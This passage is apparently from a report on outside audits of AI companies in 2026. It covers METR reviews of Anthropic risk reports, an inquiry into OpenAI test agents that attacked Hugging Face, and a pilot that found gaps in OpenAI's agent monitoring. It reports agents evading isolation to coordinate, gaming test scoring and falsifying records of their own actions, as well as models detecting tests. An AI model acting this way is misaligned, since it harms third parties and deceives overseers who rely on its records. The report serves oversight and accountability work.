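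A review can also prompt a company to correct its report. METR (2026) assessed two versions of the Opus 4.6 report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the March one.

In May, however, METR (2026) concluded that part of another Anthropic report, on the risk from models automating AI research and development, did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) identified problems with a survey, including its sample size and the granularity of its questions.

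For the next edition, in August, METR reviewed two sections on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but they state that Anthropic made no redactions and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks.

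METR also had extensive internal data for the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which a yes-or-no verdict on safety would have left out.

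Outsiders can't fully repeat METR's reasoning. thezvi's blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR as saying that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk "were redacted". METR had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions, so readers at least know that part of the evidence is missing.

### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

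In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to examine what the agents had done. In August, the researchers reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI's test would be scored.

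Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. The visit was originally planned for two days, but when the researchers asked how OpenAI had selected its data, the company invited them back for two more. After they reported that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited them back again and provided a fuller set. If they had received a fixed set of files with no chance to ask questions, they could have assumed that the evidence was complete.

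Even the fuller set lacked a small fraction of the agents' activity, and it was so large that the researchers left much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but the analysis includes only those that used the message board, so it can't show what share of the agents that could have joined the attack did so. That share would be the natural baseline for checking whether later models behave better.

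In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions, always on a small scale. Auditors who check a sample of records rely on those records being accurate, and for AI agents they now need to check that accuracy too. In an October post, METR argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as carefully as their most important security systems.

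The outside researchers could not establish whether the risk had fallen since the attack, because OpenAI's fixes were outside the scope of their investigation. OpenAI published its own report on the same day they published theirs (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). They had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims.

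### Testing a safeguard from inside

METR and Redwood came closer to testing a safeguard in a pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. Each sent one researcher to look for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, a Reuters report, describes several, including one that could have left hundreds of an agent's actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness affecting the safeguards in its products, but they had not verified the fixes, so outsiders have only the company's word that the risk is lower.

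The terms of these five exercises varied a great deal:

| Exercise in 2026 | What the outsiders examined | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 sabotage report (March) | Full report, draft of an internal review, written answers | METR published its view of each redaction |
| Misalignment section (October) | Anthropic's internal report only | Anthropic could veto or redact the review |
| Automated research section (November) | Private report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact, and METR could disclose that it had |
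| Hugging Face attack (August) | Transcripts, messages and files | OpenAI could redact, and the researchers could describe their terms and flag important gaps |
| OpenAI's monitoring system (October) | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions independently |

The researchers in the last row could examine OpenAI's code but could publish relatively little, though OpenAI received their full 61-page report. Better access for an auditor helps the public only if the auditor can publish enough to support or contradict the company's claim. METR and Redwood expect greater transparency in future evaluations.

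### Pledges and legal duties

Companies arranged all five exercises voluntarily. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to have outside evaluators embedded in the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. There has been some progress since then, but it is limited. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed their terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangements, so they didn't receive the access Anthropic described, and the OpenAI pilot ended before the pledges. METR's November review is the best sign so far of what wider access could provide.

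Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and California has provided for a registry of auditors. Whether an audit tests a company's claims of progress depends on what it covers. An auditor could confirm that a company had followed its own safety policy without checking any of its harm counts. An audit in 2028 can check a trend since 2026 only if the company has kept its 2026 logs, tests and models.

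Annual audits may also come too late for serious incidents. METR wants companies to log cases where AI agents misbehave and investigate the most serious ones in depth. According to The Decoder, METR would prefer independent researchers to lead these investigations, or at least review them. A fixed rule for which incidents get outside investigation or review would prevent a company from inviting outsiders only when it expects a favourable result.

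### Can the auditors be independent?

An auditor who needs a company's permission has a reason to avoid offending it. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face investigation, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues disclose that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers again, and that this worry affected their judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their main conclusions. The disclosure makes the report more credible, but it also shows that an unpaid auditor can feel pressure.

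A company's right to withdraw can bias the published results even if every auditor is honest. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with four companies, any participant could leave without the public finding out. Participants could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR noted this only when it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot for "robust accountability". If the companies with the worst results had left, the average result would have looked safer even though no company had reduced its risk. Auditors could prevent this by announcing each review before it starts, so that the public would notice if a report never appeared. Regulators could also choose the auditors, or pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to.

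### Cost and confidentiality

Outside checks can be expensive. The Hugging Face investigation covered little more than a week of activity but required three specialists, repeated visits and a lot of computing. In August, METR announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months, which few other evaluators could match. A small developer might not be able to afford an audit of every category, so a rule requiring one could favour its largest competitors.

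The amount of work depends heavily on the claim. Checking last year's self-harm failures against the same test takes far less work than investigating everything a model might do. In the invented audit, dividing the log into groups reduced the upper bound from 500 to 100 with no extra reading. A regulator could require detailed audits of the most severe harms each year and audit the others in rotation, without telling companies in advance which would come next.

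Companies also fear that evaluators will carry their secrets to competitors, Reuters reported in October. In the monitoring pilot, OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who used company devices that never left the building. The concern has some basis, as METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in August, including the theft of a key for using public models. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

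Users have their own interest in confidentiality, because the most useful records for checking self-harm or medical advice are private conversations. Auditors can read these on the company's premises with names removed, then publish only how many they read and how many the company had put in the wrong category. For most categories, readers would learn nothing about a user or the company's technology from those two numbers. They could still repeat the sampling calculation above if they also knew how the auditor had chosen the records.

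### Training for the test

Publishing a list of harm categories tells developers what their models will be tested on. This is partly the purpose, since a developer that works on preventing self-harm because it has to report on it may protect people. But the model may learn to handle the test questions without becoming safer in other conversations.

An auditor can check whether an improvement extends beyond a published test by writing new questions in the same category. Suppose a model's failure rate on a published self-harm test falls from 8 to 1 per cent. If the old and new models both fail 8 per cent of the auditor's questions, the improvement applies only to the published test. If the new model instead fails 2 per cent, most of the improvement extends to new questions. The auditor would have to replace the questions after each use.

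New questions are less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested, which was one of METR's main concerns about Opus 4.6. Records from ordinary use can help, because those conversations were not written as tests. If a company reports far fewer failures in tests but a random sample of real conversations shows no change in the failure rate, the test result is a poor guide to the remaining risk.

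Developers may also neglect harms that aren't on the list. Auditors could set aside part of each sample to search without fixed categories, and describe any serious harm they find.
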